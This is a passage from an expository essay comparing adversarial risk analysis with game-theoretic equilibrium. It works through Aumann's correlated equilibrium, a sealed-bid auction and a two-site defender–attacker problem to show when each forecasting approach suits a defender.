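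### Aumann's derivation of equilibrium

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, identified that assumption. A *correlated equilibrium* is a set of probabilities for combinations of actions such that, if a device drew a combination and told each player only their own action, no player would expect to gain by choosing a different one.

One of Aumann's examples is the game of chicken, in which each player yields or holds firm. If both yield, each gets 6. If only one holds firm, he gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both hold firm, each gets 0. Suppose a device picks with equal probability among the three outcomes in which somebody yields, and tells each player only his own move. A player told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or hold firm, so he expects 4 if he obeys and 3.5 if he doesn't. A player told to hold firm knows that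 the other will yield, so he gets 7 if he obeys and 6 if he doesn't. If both obey, each gets 5 on average, compared with 4.67 in the Nash equilibrium where both randomise.

Aumann showed that players don't need a device if they are rational and have a common prior. He describes the world as a set of possible states, each specifying everything, including what every player does. Each player knows something about the true state and takes the best action given that knowledge.

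1. Take all the states in which a player chooses some action. In each of them, the action is at least as good for him as any other, given what he knows there.
2. The action is therefore at least as good on average over those states.
3. This is true of every player. If they all give the states the same probabilities, one set of probabilities for the combinations of actions satisfies all of them at once, which makes it a correlated equilibrium.

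In the two-site problem with *v* known to be 30, the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, so assuming a common prior narrows the forecast from any value to exactly 3/13. The information Harsanyi said was missing is therefore mostly an assumption about shared beliefs, and Kadane and Larkey had some reason to leave it out.

Aumann defends the common prior assumption by arguing that people should hold different probabilities only if they have different information. Tastes are personal, he argues, but a person can sensibly ask an expert for better probabilities. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls this defence purely formal and finds it hard to give the assumption any real meaning. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, also denies that Bayesian rationality must lead to correlated equilibrium.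 It is hard to say what shared starting point the beliefs of a port authority and a militant group could have come from.

Aumann's better argument is that without the assumption, players may assign different probabilities to the same combinations of actions, and almost anything can happen. In one of his examples, whatever one player wins the other loses, yet each expects to win 3. Both act rationally on their own beliefs, but at least one is badly wrong.

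ARA permits the same thing. The defender expects to lose 16.1 instead of 46.2 only because she assumes the attacker is wrong about her. Before she relies on the lower figure, she should be able to explain why he would make that mistake, for example because his scouts cannot see inside the buildings.

Aumann agrees with Kadane and Larkey that the defender should have probabilities for the attacker's actions, but they disagree about which probabilities are reasonable. In Aumann's account, people do not toss coins to choose their actions, and the 3/13 would describe the defender's uncertainty about an attacker who knows exactly what he will do. *Assessing Strategic Risk* (Aumann and Dreze, 2005) proves that a player with consistent preferences acts as if she had such probabilities, whether or not her opponent plays well.

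### Where the reasoning stops

Harsanyi's question about where a probability comes from applies again to the last probability in ARA, at the level where the defender ends the chain of nested beliefs. Rios and Rios Insua rely on their test that the recommendation must hold when that probability changes.

An auction shows how much the equilibrium assumption can matter. In *One-Sided Decision Support for Competitive Bidding*, Rios, Rios Insua and Banks advise a bidder who submits a sealed bid against one rival. The higher bid wins, and the winner pays that amount. The item is worth 100 to her, and she thinks it is worth between 60 and 90 to him, most likely 80. To avoid an endless regress of what each bidder thinks the other expects, they assume he predicts her bid with a rule of thumb. He takes the lower of his estimate of the item's value to her and what he thinks she believes it is worth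 to him, and expects her to bid about 70% of that figure.

The bidder believes her rival thinks she underestimates the item's value to him by about 50. If it is worth 80 to him, he expects her to estimate about 30 and bid about 0.7 × 30 = 21, so he bids a little more. Across 1,000 simulated rivals, her best bid is 30.6, with an expected profit of 68.5.

If she has no such beliefs, they assume that he thinks every bid from 0 up to her supposed valuation is equally likely. His chance of winning with a bid *a* is then proportional to *a*. He maximises (value − *a*) × *a*, so he bids half his value, an amount between 30 and 45. Her best bid is now about 44.3, and her expected profit is about 55.3.

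| Her bid | Expected profit if he follows the rule of thumb | Expected profit if he bids half his value |
|---|---|---|
| 30.6 | 68.5 | 0.2 |
| 44.3 | 55.7 | 55.3 |

She should bid 30.6 only if she is more than about 81% sure of the first account. Rios and colleagues note that the second answer no longer depends on her deeper beliefs, but it depends on the uniform distribution that replaced them. The stopping point is therefore arbitrary here, so she should compare several before she bids.

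Game theory helps a bidder less than this weakness might suggest. If both values were common knowledge and his was 80, she would bid 80 in the usual equilibrium and make a profit of 20. If the values are private, the equilibrium requires each bidder to know the distribution of the other's value. When the two distributions differ, according to Banks and colleagues, there is no general formula for the equilibrium, and the usual way of computing it is unstable, though a 2014 method works.

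Auctions have one advantage over terrorism for forecasting, because rivals leave records of their bids. Rios and colleagues cite a system that an oil company used to allocate its bidding money as a case where past data can supply the forecast directly. A bidder with such records can answer Harsanyi without the regress. A seller writing the rules of a new kind of auction has no record of how anyone bids under them, so equilibrium is more useful there.

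### Objections from practice

**An attacker may reproduce the analysis.** If an attacker knows the defender's inputs, he can work out what ARA recommends, however well she hides the protection itself. This objection is strong for a defender who always takes the single best option. In the two-site problem, she could choose a site at random instead and keep the result of the draw secret. Her expected losses are:

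| | Attacker with unknown *r* | Attacker who reproduces her analysis |
|---|---|---|
| She protects the monument | 16.1 | 67.5 |
| She protects the waterworks | 47.8 | 48 |
| She protects the monument with probability 6/7 | 20.6 | 17.1 |

The random schedule raises the defender's expected loss by 4.5 if the attacker can't reproduce the analysis and lowers it by about 50 if he can. She should use it if she thinks there is more than about an 8% chance that he can. The schedule is weak against an attacker who knows only part of the analysis. If he is sure that she always protects the monument, her expected loss is 64.3.

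A confident forecast may be wrong. When the attacker can see the protection, a defender who is sure that *v* is below 30 protects the monument and expects to lose 11.3 less than a worst-case planner. If *v* is really 35, the attacker attacks the waterworks and she loses 160, 112 more than the planner would. Relying on her forecast lowers her expected loss only if the chance of such an error is below about 9%.

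A supporter of ARA can reply that a defender who sees a 10% chance of error should have included that chance in her distribution. This is correct, but overconfident people don't notice their overconfidence. The defender can protect herself by calculating how large an error would reverse her choice, and by choosing the cautious option when that error is easy to imagine.

**Beliefs about a hidden enemy are hard to check.** A standard way to measure someone's probability for an event is to ask at what odds she would bet on it. Aumann and Dreze point out that this may not work for an opponent's move, because offering the bet can change the game. In their example, two players each choose between two actions. They get 7 each if both choose the second and 1 each if both choose the first, so the second is the obvious choice. If each is also given a bet that pays 8 when the other chooses the first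 action, they get 9 each if both choose the first and still 7 each if both choose the second, so what either will do is no longer obvious. Likewise, if a city paid its officials for correctly predicting an attack on the waterworks, an attacker who heard of it might expect them to guard the place less carefully.

In practice, ARA puts each judgement in writing, so a reviewer can dispute any of them separately. Equilibrium still has an advantage, because two analysts who agree on the payoffs will usually reach the same equilibrium, while their ARA forecasts can differ if they stop at different levels of reasoning, as the auction shows. A reviewer should therefore check the bottom level most carefully.

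**Equilibrium also needs payoffs that nobody knows.** This reply is weaker than supporters of ARA suggest, because a game theorist can put distributions on the payoffs too, and the defender needs the attacker's payoffs under either approach. Banks and colleagues also object that game theory assumes the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible. That is true of worst-case planning but not of equilibrium in general, since the attacker in the two-site equilibrium usually strikes the site where the defender has less to lose. Banks and colleagues concede that none of their criticisms is decisive.

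Choosing among several equilibria is a more serious problem, and so is forecasting an opponent who has already departed from equilibrium. Liu and Xiong discuss the *centipede game*, in which two players alternate for up to 100 turns, each choosing either to stop or to let the stakes grow. A rational player who reasons back from the last turn should stop at once, but people in experiments seldom do. A player who reaches the 66th turn and still forecasts that her opponent will stop at his next turn is ignoring 65 moves that contradict the theory.

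Not all game theorists who work on defence see the two approaches as rivals. Rios and Rios Insua cite papers by Kjell Hausken and by Louis Anthony Cox, who also criticised the event trees, as combining game theory with risk analysis. Camacho and colleagues agree with Hausken's more recent argument that security games are a powerful and flexible tool for defence problems. They object to the assumption that each side knows the other's payoffs, or that both share a prior, but keep the rest of the framework.

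### Which contests favour each approach

Kadane and Larkey thought that the difference between playing once and playing repeatedly matters more in their approach than in conventional game theory. Whether a defender should forecast an opponent without assuming equilibrium also depends largely on this difference.

In a single contest, the attacker has had no chance to learn how the defender behaves, so his beliefs about her need not be right. The case for ARA is strongest when she also has good intelligence about those beliefs. Suppose an informant reports that he expects her to protect the waterworks. If the report is true, she can protect the monument and lose 12. Even if a false report would mean that he is certain she will protect the monument, acting on the report is better than the equilibrium as long as the report has more than about a 38% chance of being true.

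If the contest repeats and the attacker has fixed habits, the defender can forecast his choices from his past attacks. Aumann recalls the statistician Leonard Savage's point that people with different reasonable priors reach similar conclusions after enough observations. If the attacker attacks the waterworks one time in ten whatever she does, about 20 attacks will usually be enough to show that the rate is below 3/13, and she can protect the monument.

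If the attacker learns, that record is misleading, because he changes his behaviour in response to hers. If she protects the monument every time, he will eventually notice and start attacking the waterworks, and her loss will rise to 67.5. The game theorists are right that against such an attacker she must plan for an opponent who forecasts her correctly, and the random schedule, with an expected loss of 17.1, is the better choice.

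The case for either method is weaker when a defender faces an attacker only once and knows almost nothing about him. ARA then relies on a uniform distribution that she can't justify, and equilibrium analysis relies on a common prior that doesn't exist. She can still limit her expected loss to 46.2, whatever he wants or believes, by protecting the waterworks with probability 0.95 and keeping the result of the random draw secret.
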